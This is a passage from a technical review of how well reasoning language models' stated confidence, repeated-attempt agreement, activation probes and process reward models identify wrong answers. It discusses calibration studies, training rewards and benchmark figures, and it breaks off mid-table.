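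Podolak and Verma controlled the amount of reasoning directly. When the model reasoned for 100–500 tokens instead of none, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.80 and its accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. On factual questions, AUROC improved even though accuracy did not. But the model was still badly overconfident. Its stated confidence averaged about 95% on right answers and about 80% on wrong ones, or 89% overall, which is roughly 26 points above its 63% accuracy. This is compatible with what critics of longer reasoning found, because stated confidence can become much better at ranking right answers above wrong ones while remaining poorly calibrated.

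In the same study, a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, read only the chain and predicted the answer. The uncertainty in its predictions identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, against 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. A reader with the full chain can apparently identify wrong answers about as well as the model that wrote it. Podolak and Verma also conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own certainty and that its stated confidence merely summarises the alternatives it has written down, but the evidence for this is weaker. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so the two models did not simply extract the same information, and probes of internal activations can outperform stated confidence.

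Mei and colleagues compared low, medium and high reasoning effort. Calibration improved on average with more effort, although they warn of growing overconfidence in their summary, and the results differ between benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and reduced calibration error by 5.5 points. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning raised its average stated confidence in those wrong answers, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Calibration error rose by the same amount, because it equals average stated confidence when every answer is wrong.

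Part of this pattern would arise even if a model had no insight into its own errors. A model that always states 90% has a calibration error of 0.30 when it is right 60% of the time, and 0.15 when it is right 75% of the time. Longer reasoning improves its calibration exactly when it improves its accuracy. In three of the four models that Mei and colleagues tested, higher accuracy correlated almost perfectly with lower calibration error, much as in this example. The correlation was weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

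Lacombe and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to guess whether scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had labelled statements in the panel's reports as low, medium, high or very high confidence. As the thinking budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, the model went from 6 to 21.3 points overconfident, meaning that its guesses were higher than the scientists' labels on average. Its accuracy also fell, from 45.0% at small budgets to 35.7% at 768 tokens, before recovering to 41.7% at the maximum. Longer thinking made the model worse at this task, but the experiment did not measure its stated confidence in its own answers. A model can guess these labels badly and still estimate accurately how often its guesses are right.

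Hiremath and Hiremath provide the weakest evidence, since only 42% of the replies they collected were usable. They also report calibration errors that cannot be right, because expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Without reasoning, they report a calibration error of 0.044 but a gap of 0.49. The gap halved to 0.245 when the model reasoned at length, because accuracy rose from 46% to 74%. If the gaps are correct, longer reasoning reduced overconfidence in their experiment.

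*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) helps explain the remaining disagreement about factual questions. It tested the same two models as Yoon and colleagues. The reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had a much lower calibration error than Qwen2.5-32B on AIME problems (0.240 against 0.752) but a higher one on SimpleQA (0.702 against 0.623). Both models answered only 5–7% of SimpleQA questions correctly, whereas they answered most TriviaQA questions correctly. Reasoning usually cannot supply a fact that the model never learned, though it can correct a calculation.

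The reasoning model also left far fewer questions unanswered on two factual benchmarks, 76 against 2,492 for the non-reasoning model. This makes the comparison on SimpleQA somewhat unfair, because Zeng and colleagues excluded unanswered questions from the calibration error. The non-reasoning model's error therefore left out many questions that were too hard for it.

Longer thinking therefore probably improves stated confidence on mathematics and similar problems, where the model can test alternatives, but can make it worse on facts the model doesn't know. The gains also seem to level off. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 family models had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard effort and 0.121 at high effort, although these scores reflect accuracy as well as calibration.

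### Confidence and commitment

Even after long reasoning, a model's stated confidence may partly reflect something other than its chance of being right. Kumaran had eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Each model was then shown its answer and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence, yet their confidence predicted it better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. This was true in 15 of 16 combinations of reasoning model and benchmark.

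If a model withholds every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence will predict its choices almost by definition, even if it is an honest estimate of being right. To test whether this explains the result, Kumaran used token probabilities, which tracked correctness better than stated confidence did in the non-reasoning models, and removed the part of stated confidence that they could account for. The remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). The test is less convincing for reasoning models, because their token probabilities predict correctness less well.

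Stated confidence is still somewhat useful, since every model withheld wrong answers more often than right ones. But letting a model withhold doubtful answers and then checking its stated confidence does not provide two independent safeguards, because both are likely to fail if the model is inclined to treat a wrong answer as correct.

### Training for calibration

Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a careful solution, and a wrong answer gets 0 however confident the model was.

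Damani and colleagues add a penalty based on the Brier score, in a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If q is the stated confidence and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = c − (q − c)²

A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one with 90% confidence costs 0.81. Now suppose the model's answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is

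p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = p² − (q − p)²

The term (q − p)² is zero only if the stated confidence q equals the true probability p, so the model scores highest by stating that probability. If it has a 70% chance of being right, it scores 0.49 on average by stating 70% and 0.40 by stating 100%. The other term, p², grows with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

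Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the penalty alone, a model could give an answer it knows is wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. The type of penalty also matters. Under a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score probabilities, an answer that is 50% likely to be correct and is given with 50% confidence scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which scores 0.

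Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, use a reward of 2q − q² for right answers and −q² for wrong ones, where q is the model's stated confidence. This is the RLCR reward multiplied out. In their experiment, the share of wrong answers given with more than 70% confidence fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to state its confidence before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves questions like this one, but afterwards it can judge its particular answer. If the model gets a problem right in six of eight training attempts, the target for the early estimate is 75% in all eight. The target for the later estimate is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two.

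| Training and test questions | Calibration error without it | With it | Accuracy without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, questions like those in training (HotpotQA) | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| RLCR, six unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Guo, Gu and colleagues, factual questions | 0.383 | 0.049 | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| CALIBER, 7B model, maths | 0.211 | 0.028 | 78.9% | 78.0% |
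| CALIBER, 7B model, SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| CALIBER, 30B model, SimpleQA | 0.942 | 0.399 | 5.1% | 4.9% |

The improvements are large and reduce accuracy only slightly, but calibration error is usually larger on unfamiliar questions. After training on mathematics, the models still had calibration errors of 30–40 points on SimpleQA. Stated confidence also became better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, its AUROC was 0.50 after ordinary training, no better than guessing, and 0.69 after RLCR.

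The case for two estimates instead of one is less clear. On mathematics, CALIBER's 7B model had a calibration error of 0.028, against 0.059 for the best method with a single estimate. In the 30B model the lead over RLCR was small (0.022 against 0.029), and RLCR ranked answers slightly better. Another method had a calibration error of 0.023 because it gave nearly every answer the same confidence. Its AUROC was 0.508, so it is as useless for choosing what to check as Estimator C in the earlier example. Finlay and colleagues also picked the best version of each model using the same mathematics questions they report results on, which makes all of these figures look better than they should. Their stronger evidence is that swapping the two targets made calibration worse on every unfamiliar benchmark.

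The two estimates also indicate how much a model's own chain informs its confidence. On unfamiliar questions, reasoning raised the 7B model's confidence by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 points when it was wrong. These changes are small, so the final figure seems to reflect mostly the question rather than the particular attempt. That limits its value for deciding whether a specific chain went wrong.

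Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to flag doubt within the chain, which could show a reviewer where to look. A right answer earned 5 points without a flag and 3.5 with one. A wrong answer lost 2 points without a flag and earned 0 with one. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that had a flag rose from 38% to 59%. But the training checks only the final answer, not whether the flagged step is the faulty one. RLCR and CALIBER also check only the final answer, so they reward confidence even when a flawed chain happens to reach the right answer.

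### Current models

Three 2026 papers that tested versions of GPT-5.6 Sol show how much calibration depends on the task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examines how well models answer questions from evidence, and *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) covers a visual task.

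| Task | Stated confidence minus accuracy, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Resolving open conjectures | 51 points |
| Answering from evidence (answers with 90–100% confidence) | about 16 points |
| Detecting AI-generated portraits | 0.1 points |

On the conjectures, the model put its chance of success at 61.7% on average but succeeded in 10.3% of cases. Its Brier score was 0.351. Giving every conjecture a 10.3% chance would have scored 0.092, so the base rate was a much better estimate than the model's own. The model tended to give higher probabilities to the conjectures it resolved, so its estimates were still somewhat useful for ranking them.

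Calibration also differs between developers. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find, mildly overconfident when it was buried, and underconfident by 5.7 points on the portraits. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) reports on a harder task, identifying who wrote a text. Claude models were again underconfident, while GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 13.9% confidence and 10.9% accuracy, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 43% confidence and 5% accuracy.

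Newer models are often better calibrated, but not always. On the portraits, most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, while the leading models tested in July were almost calibrated. But in *ConfidenceBench*, the recently released Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, behind Google's older 2.5 models.

Even a moderate gap between stated confidence and accuracy matters a great deal when confidence is high. When GPT-5.6 Sol answered from evidence with about 98% confidence, it was right about 82% of the time, so its error rate was about 18% instead of the 2% implied by its confidence.

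## Comparing repeated attempts and reading internal activations

A model's stated confidence usually comes from the same chain as its answer, so whatever misled the model may also inflate its confidence. A user can check further by running the model on the same question several times and comparing the answers. A researcher with access to the model's activations can also train a probe to estimate the risk of error from them. Both methods are fairly good at identifying questions that a model will get wrong, but much worse at identifying which of several attempts at the same question went wrong.

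### Agreement and semantic entropy

Attempts at the same question differ because the model picks each token partly at random. *Majority agreement*, also called self-consistency, is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. Before counting, someone has to group the answers that mean the same thing. Suppose ten attempts at a probability question give these answers:

| Answer as written | Attempts | Group |
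|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 3 | A |
| 0.75 | 2 | A |
| 75% | 1 | A |
| 2/3 | 3 | B |
| 1/2 | 1 | C |

As written, 3/4 and 2/3 tie with three of the ten attempts each, so agreement is 30%. After grouping, six attempts agree, which raises agreement to 60%.

*Semantic entropy* measures the spread over all the groups. If pᵢ is the share of attempts in group i, then

semantic entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

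If ten attempts produce three different answers with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten attempts agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

Entropy also depends on how the minority answers are distributed. When six of ten attempts agree, entropy is 0.67 if the other four share one answer and 1.23 if they all differ, though agreement is 60% either way. Higher entropy does not necessarily mean a higher risk of error here, because a single alternative answer reached by four attempts may well be right. Neither agreement nor entropy is a probability of error until someone calibrates it on labelled questions.

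Podolak and Verma sampled ten short answers per question, without reasoning, and had another model group them by meaning. Semantic entropy across these groups identified wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.56 for stated confidence without reasoning, but used about fourteen times as many tokens. When the model spent a similar number of tokens on one reasoning chain, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.72 and its accuracy was 55%, compared with 37% for the majority answer among the samples. The AUROCs are not strictly comparable, because each method predicted errors in its own set of answers.

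Agreement also provides little information about the steps. All six attempts in group A get the same score, even if one reached 3/4 through two errors that cancel out. Agreement is hard to use for proofs, which have no short answer to compare.

### When attempts share a mistake

If errors in different attempts were independent, agreement would be very strong evidence that the answer is right. For a yes-or-no question with even odds beforehand and a model that is right 78% of the time, ten agreeing attempts would imply odds of (0.78/0.22)^10, or about 300,000 to 1, in favor of their answer.

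But the attempts come from the same model, and one misconception can affect them all. Suppose the model answers 100 questions ten times each. On 80 of them, each attempt has a 95% chance of being right. On the other 20, the model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time and the right answer otherwise. Its average accuracy is 78%. All ten attempts will be right on about 48 questions (80 × 0.95^10) and will agree on the wrong answer on about 7 (20 × 0.9^10), so about 13% of the unanimous answers are wrong.

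Running the model more times does not solve this. With very many attempts, average agreement in the example settles at 94%, but the majority answer is right on only 80% of the questions.

Iwase and colleagues found that the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common answer, levelled off when they sampled up to 128 attempts per problem. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, the open model GPT-OSS-120B was right in 34% of single attempts, and majority voting levelled off at 50%. On AIME 2025, single attempts were right 79% of the time, and majority voting levelled off at 90%.

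We can't tell from these ceilings what share of the votes the winning wrong answers received. If wrong answers are scattered, the most common one may have only a fifth of the votes, and the user can still take low agreement as a warning. The danger is a large wrong majority, as on the hard puzzle moves where Pushkin and Abbé's models kept repeating the same mistake.

### Regenerating the end of a chain

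To get more information from each attempt, Iwase and colleagues also cut a chain after 75% of its tokens, had the model regenerate the rest, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. They call this *prefix consistency*. Correct answers stayed the same more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of five models and four benchmarks.

| Benchmark (GPT-OSS-120B) | Right answers that survive | Wrong answers that survive |
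|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66% | 22% |
| HMMT February 2026 (maths) | 88% | 48% |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 96% | 62% |
| Brumo 2025 (maths) | 84% | 57% |

These rates can update an existing estimate. In the running example, the chance of a wrong answer was 16%. With the AIME rates, the chance that the answer is wrong and survives is 0.16 × 0.617 = 0.099, and the chance that it is right and survives is 0.84 × 0.955 = 0.802. The risk after the answer survives is therefore 0.099/(0.099 + 0.802), or 11%. The same calculation gives the other results:

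| Survival rates from | Risk before | If the answer survives | If it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 16% | 11% | 62% |
| FrontierScience-Olympiad | 16% | 6% | 30% |

On the mathematics problems, a changed answer is strong evidence of an error, but an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that it is correct. On the science problems, a change is weaker evidence of an error because correct answers often change too.

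The survival rates come only from problems that the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. They exclude problems it failed on every attempt, where it may give the same wrong answer each time. The calculation therefore underestimates the probability of error if the attempts share a mistake. The cut also leaves the first three-quarters of the chain in place, so the new ending can build on an early error.

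Prefix consistency is most useful for choosing among attempts at one problem. Its AUROC within a problem ranged from 0.54 to 0.80 and was the highest of six signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. Stated confidence had AUROCs from 0.44 to 0.61, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The higher AUROCs for stated confidence in other studies probably come largely from separating easy questions from hard ones.

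The method can also pick the right answer when only a minority of attempts reach it. With two possible answers and very many attempts, a plain vote succeeds only if the model is right more than half of the time. Giving surviving answers more weight lowers this threshold to W/(R + W), where R and W are the survival rates of right and wrong answers. With the FrontierScience rates, the threshold is 25%. Across the 20 combinations, weighted voting matched the best accuracy of plain voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

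### How many attempts are worth running

Most of the benefit comes from the second attempt, according to Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks and measured how well agreement and stated confidence identify wrong majority answers. They also took the plain average of the two. These are the AUROCs for mathematics:

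| Attempts | Agreement | Stated confidence | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 0.71 | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |

Two attempts with both signals did better than eight attempts with either signal alone. In other sciences, AUROC rose from 0.74 with one stated confidence to 0.80 with two attempts and both signals, and to 0.82 with eight. In the humanities, the corresponding figures were 0.69, 0.75 and 0.77. The exact weights hardly mattered. The early gain was large partly because two attempts can only agree or disagree. Agreement alone therefore sorts questions into two groups, and stated confidence can rank them within each group.

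Del and colleagues conclude that agreement does not overtake stated confidence with up to eight attempts. This holds for the averages across subjects, but in law agreement reached 0.67 and stated confidence 0.59.

These AUROCs pool all the questions in a task, which is appropriate for deciding whether to trust an answer. They do not show that the combined score is calibrated or that it can pick the better of two attempts at the same question.

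### How researchers train a probe

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. These are the activations. Training a probe on them usually takes five steps:

1. Collect chains for questions with known answers.
2. Label each chain 1 if its final answer is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. Record the activations at one layer, often at the chain's last token.
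4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations.
5. Test it on new questions.

The logistic regression has the form

P(answer wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure looks for weights that give high probabilities to wrong chains and low ones to right chains, with a penalty for large weights. The penalty and the test on new questions are both important. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, has 2,048 activations per token at each layer. With only 100 training chains, some set of weights would almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels were random.

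A trained probe costs almost nothing to run. But it needs the model's activations, which developers of closed models generally do not release.

The probe is trained on labels that mark wrong answers, so it estimates the probability that the final answer is wrong. It learns to treat a chain as correct if its errors were fixed or cancel each other out.

### Hidden error awareness

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claims for probes. They trained a probe on Qwen2.5-3B's solutions to 100 MATH problems and tested it on 200 others.

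| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe | 0.95 |
| Agreement among five attempts | 0.82 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.72 |
| Stated confidence | 0.67 |

The model's stated confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 4.55 for wrong answers and 4.87 for right ones. In one problem about how much milk a farmer collects in a week, the model multiplied the daily amount by 30 instead of 7 and stated a confidence of 5, while the probe estimated a 93% chance of error. Activations from the end of the first step already gave an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the text of that step. Yuan and colleagues conclude that models detect their own reasoning errors internally while expressing confidence in them.

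They then tried four ways of using the signal to get better answers:

- **Steering.** They subtracted the probe's "error direction" from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by at most 4 percentage points, and the strongest setting cost the 3B model 6 points.
- **Selection.** They sampled up to 12 chains and kept the one with the lowest error score. With 12 chains, the 3B model reached 62%, against 75% for majority voting, although 88% of the problems had at least one right chain.
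- **Self-correction.** They asked the model to revise its answers. Revising every answer cost 3 points, and revising only those that were actually wrong gained 1 point.
- **Patching.** They blended activations from a right chain into a wrong one. An equal blend reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

They infer from these failures that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not cause it. The patching result is poor evidence for this because the intervention destroyed the output, so it cannot show what the model does with the signal. The tests were also small. In one variant, subtracting the error direction raised a 7B model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, which would be consistent with two more correct answers out of 15.

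The 0.95 is well above most of the paper's other results. The paper reports AUROCs on held-out problems for five models, and the other four scored between 0.72 and 0.85. Another table, based on 89 chains, lists a full-chain AUROC of 0.80 for the 3B model. The claim that the first step contains 98% of the available signal relies on this lower figure.

The text classifier was a weak comparison because it read only the first step and used weighted word counts, which cannot show whether a calculation is right. The activations also contain information about the question, so the probe could have reached 0.79 partly by recognising hard problems, before the model had made any error. Yuan and colleagues checked for this by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem. On the 18 problems where the 3B model had both, error scores were 0.55 standard deviations higher for wrong attempts. If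 the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. For a 7B reasoning model with 14 such problems, wrong attempts had lower error scores on average, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

The highest AUROC in training, 0.98, was for a 72B model that solved only 33% of the problems, while the 3B model solved 53%. The experiments capped chains at 512 or 1,024 tokens, so the larger model may often have reached the limit before answering. A probe on the last token could then score well just by detecting unfinished chains.

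Even so, some signal probably remains after allowing for difficulty. But finding that an attempt is somewhat more likely to be wrong is a much weaker result than detecting specific errors.

### Calibration and early stopping

Probes are more convincing as a source of calibrated probabilities. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on activations from just before the answer, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3-14B, the probe's calibration error on new TriviaQA questions was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for stated confidence. On the much harder SimpleQA, it was 0.075, compared with 0.661.

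To extend this benefit to users who cannot see activations, they also replaced the confidence figures in the model's own chains with the probe's estimates and trained a model on the edited chains. On unfamiliar question sets, the calibration error of its stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Giving every chain for a question the average estimate lowered the error slightly further, to 0.099, so the differences between individual chains contributed little to the improvement.

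Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether a model's intermediate answers are right. They split reasoning chains at words such as "wait" and "alternatively", had another model label each intermediate answer as right or wrong, and trained the probe on the activations at the end of each part. They then stopped an 8B reasoning model and accepted its current answer as soon as the probe's estimated probability that the answer was right was high enough.

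| Stopping threshold | Tokens saved | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 0% | 88.6% |
| 90% | 19% | 88.6% |
| 85% | 24% | 88.2% |

For the same token budget, stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, while stopping based on the probe's estimates gave 87.4%. This shows that the estimates are useful in practice, but early stopping is easier than finding errors. It only requires recognising when an answer is safe to accept, and about three-quarters of this model's intermediate answers were right.

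A probe's probabilities often become unreliable on new kinds of questions, even when it still ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. On AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues' probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of 0.76, close to the 0.80 of a probe trained on AIME, but its calibration error was 0.28 rather than 0.10. Xi and colleagues saw the same pattern when they applied a probe trained on factual questions to mathematics. Yuan and colleagues' mathematics probes ranked answers only slightly better than chance on school science questions, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

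### Errors that probes miss

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) tested whether probes respond to wrong steps. They took arithmetic problems with two to four steps, replaced an earlier result with a wrong one, and trained a probe to distinguish the altered problems from the originals. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.985 in all five model settings and stayed above 0.91 on kinds of error it had not seen in training. But the same probe could not predict whether the error would lead to a wrong final answer (AUROC 0.47 to 0.53).

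The contrast illustrates the difference between a chain error and an answer error. The second result is less surprising than it looks, because the probe had learned to detect the presence of an error and every problem in the failure test contained one. A probe trained to predict failure might do better. There were also few failures to predict, since the models solved only 23–31% of the original problems and the planted errors lowered this by 4 to 8 points. Success with planted errors also doesn't show that a probe would detect errors the model makes itself.

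Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied the models' own errors on a much larger scale, with 144,000 chains from each of two Qwen3 reasoning models. They had the models continue wrong chains from many different points, usually eight or sixteen times per point, and sorted the chains into three groups based on how often the continuations reached the right answer. A chain counts as missed if the probe gave its answer at least a 50% chance of being right.

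| Wrong chains in which… | Missed, 4B model | Missed, 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| continuations almost never succeed, even from the start | 72% | 80% |
| one step ends nearly all chance of success | 71% | 81% |
| success stays possible to the end | 49% | 47% |

The probe was well calibrated overall, with an error of about 0.02, but it could still miss most of the wrong chains in two groups because wrong chains were a minority. It did best on chains that the model could still have rescued and worst on those with little or no chance of recovery. This pattern depends on how the probe was trained as well as on the activations. A second probe, trained partly on the success rates of continuations, used the same activations but ranked the second and third groups in the opposite order.

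Subhnil and colleagues also used a stronger text-based baseline than Yuan and colleagues. A classifier using eleven simple features of the full chain, such as how often the model backtracks, had an AUROC of 0.77–0.78, compared with 0.81 for the probe. Reading the activations therefore improved AUROC by 0.03–0.04, far less than the earlier gap between 0.59 and 0.79.

The probes also could not reliably find the step that ended the chance of success, so reviewers cannot yet rely on probes to show them where to look. In the 4B model, a probe trained for this purpose came within two steps of it 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.9% for a rule that always guessed the same relative position, late in the chain. The labels may partly explain this result, because a handful of continuations per point locates the decisive step only roughly.

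### Choosing among chains

Researchers disagree about whether a probe can pick the best of several chains. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what each probe learned to distinguish and what the researchers compared it with.

| Study | What the probe learned to separate | Result when choosing |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Right and wrong chains on different problems | Worse than majority voting |
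| Xi and colleagues | Right and wrong chains across many questions | About the same as majority voting |
| Li and Zhu | Right and wrong attempts at the same problem | As good as or better than a text-based checker in 15 of 16 tests |

Yuan and colleagues trained on one chain per problem, so their probe never saw a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem. It could do well in training by learning which problems are hard, but that would not help it choose among attempts at one problem. When Xi and colleagues tested their own probe on attempts at the same question, its AUROC was only about 0.65 for one model and 0.64 for the other, below its overall AUROC on every question set.

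Li and Zhu (2026), in *HSRM*, removed this shortcut. They sampled 64 attempts at each training problem and trained a small network to score right attempts above wrong ones. For each pair of a right and a wrong attempt at the same problem, the training penalty is

ln(1 + exp(−(s_right − s_wrong)))

where s is the network's score. The penalty is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.05 if the right attempt leads by 3 and 3.05 if it trails by 3. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, so recognising a hard problem cannot reduce the penalty. The network has to find differences between the attempts. It also reads the activations at the end of every step, which gives it more to work with than a single token.

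How well these methods appear to work also depends on what they are compared with. With eight attempts per problem on the 3B model, Yuan and colleagues' probe reached 63%, compared with 60% for a random choice and 67% for a majority vote. Li and Zhu mainly compare their network with single attempts and other trained checkers, so their results do not show that it beats majority voting. A 7-billion-parameter checker trained to score the text of each step also did better than their network on the harder benchmarks.

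Some apparent successes of activation probes may be possible without reading activations. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four answers to each of 39 questions that had both right and wrong attempts. It picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. But a selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it had hit the token limit, picked a right answer 35 times. In a second test with 32 groups of answers, the probe was right 27 times and the surface selector 24, a difference too small to show whether reading activations helped.

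Using a probe to select among attempts would be most valuable for proofs and other long outputs, which have no short answers to vote on. Li and Zhu's method is also hardest to apply there, because it needs final answers to label its training chains.

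## Scoring each step with a process reward model

A process reward model is a language model trained to score every step of a reasoning chain. It needs only the chain's text, which is useful because few users can read a model's activations. The scores help a reviewer decide which steps to check, whereas repeated attempts reveal little about which step went wrong. The scores can also be combined into an estimate for the whole chain, but how to combine them depends on which of two things a step score means.

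### The two meanings of a step score

*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026) inserts a special marker after each step and uses a small classifier to turn the activations at each marker into a probability. One pass through the text scores every step, and each score depends only on the question and the text up to that point. Other process reward models write a short analysis of each step before giving a verdict.

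In their paper, the score is the probability that the step is correct (a *correctness score*). They note that other researchers train models to estimate the probability that continuing from this point leads to a right final answer (a *success score*). Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*. Jia and colleagues use a variant of the correctness score that estimates whether the text so far contains an error anywhere.

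Take the customer who buys 17 pens at $4 each and pays with $100. Suppose the model writes 17 × 4 = 64, and that it would notice the slip and reach $32 in three out of four continuations. Ideal scores would look roughly like this:

| Step | This step is correct | Every step so far is correct | The answer will be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 × 4 = 64 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Check: 40 + 28 = 68, so it is 68 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
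| 100 − 68 = 32 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A correct step can also have a low success score. For example, a correct first line in a solution to a very hard problem should get a correctness score near 1 but a success score of perhaps 0.05.

Correctness scores are evidence about whether the chain contains an error, while success scores are evidence about whether the final answer is wrong. A success score also depends on which model continues the chain, because a strong model may correct an error that a weak one would not.

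### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get labels is to have people mark the steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) introduced PRM800K, a dataset of roughly 40,000 chains on mathematics problems, in which annotators stopped at the first error in each chain. Such labels are expensive, and people disagree about them. For *LSR-Ben*, a set of 3,595 solutions to science and logic problems, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) paid annotators $2 per solution. The solutions averaged 13.7 steps and took about ten minutes each to label. At that pace, one person would need about six hours to label a 500-step chain. Sun and colleagues discarded about 15% of solutions, and all three annotators agreed on only about three-quarters of the rest.

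A cheaper method is to cut a chain after each step, have a model complete it many times, and use the fraction of right answers as the step's label. These labels have sampling noise. If the true chance of success is 75%, 16 completions could easily give 10 right answers or 14, so the label could be 0.63 or 0.88. The noise is worse when researchers turn the count into a yes-or-no label for correctness. If they call a step correct when at least one of eight completions succeeds, a wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time will be labeled correct 57% of the time.

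Jia and colleagues label each chain using only its final answer. They assume that a chain with a right answer has no wrong step and that a chain with a wrong answer has at least one, but the label doesn't show which. They first trained a model to make its highest step-level error probability match the chain's label, but it learned to give almost every step a probability near zero and to raise it only at the last step, where the answer is visible. They then replaced the maximum with a weighted average of the error probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, in which step t has a weight proportional to exp(pₜ/α). With probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 and α = 0.2, the average is 0.76, close to the maximum. With α = 1 it is 0.45, so the other steps have more influence and the model cannot rely on the last one alone.

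This method is noisy because it labels flawed working "sound" when the answer is right. In the models that Ding and colleagues tested, 20–40% of right answers had flawed working.

Gadetsky and colleagues train a process reward model without any labels. For each possible position of the first error, they insert a plus sign after every earlier step and a minus sign after the suspected one, then measure the probability that a general-purpose model assigns to those signs. The general-purpose model scores several chains together, so that each provides context for the next, and the process reward model learns to choose positions that get high scores. Errors that the general-purpose model tends to miss add noise to this training signal. Gadetsky and colleagues also had to correct a flaw in the scoring, because scores could become misleadingly high when the suspected position was the same for every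 chain in a batch, regardless of where the errors were.

### Finding the first wrong step

The standard test is ProcessBench, the 3,400 mathematics solutions that experts marked for Zheng and colleagues. A scorer has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which it names exactly the right step, and b is the share of sound solutions that it clears, then its score is

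F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A scorer that never flags an error gets zero. The figures below are percentages. The average covers all four parts of the benchmark, which range from school problems (GSM8K) to olympiad problems (Omni-MATH).

| Training labels | Base model | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
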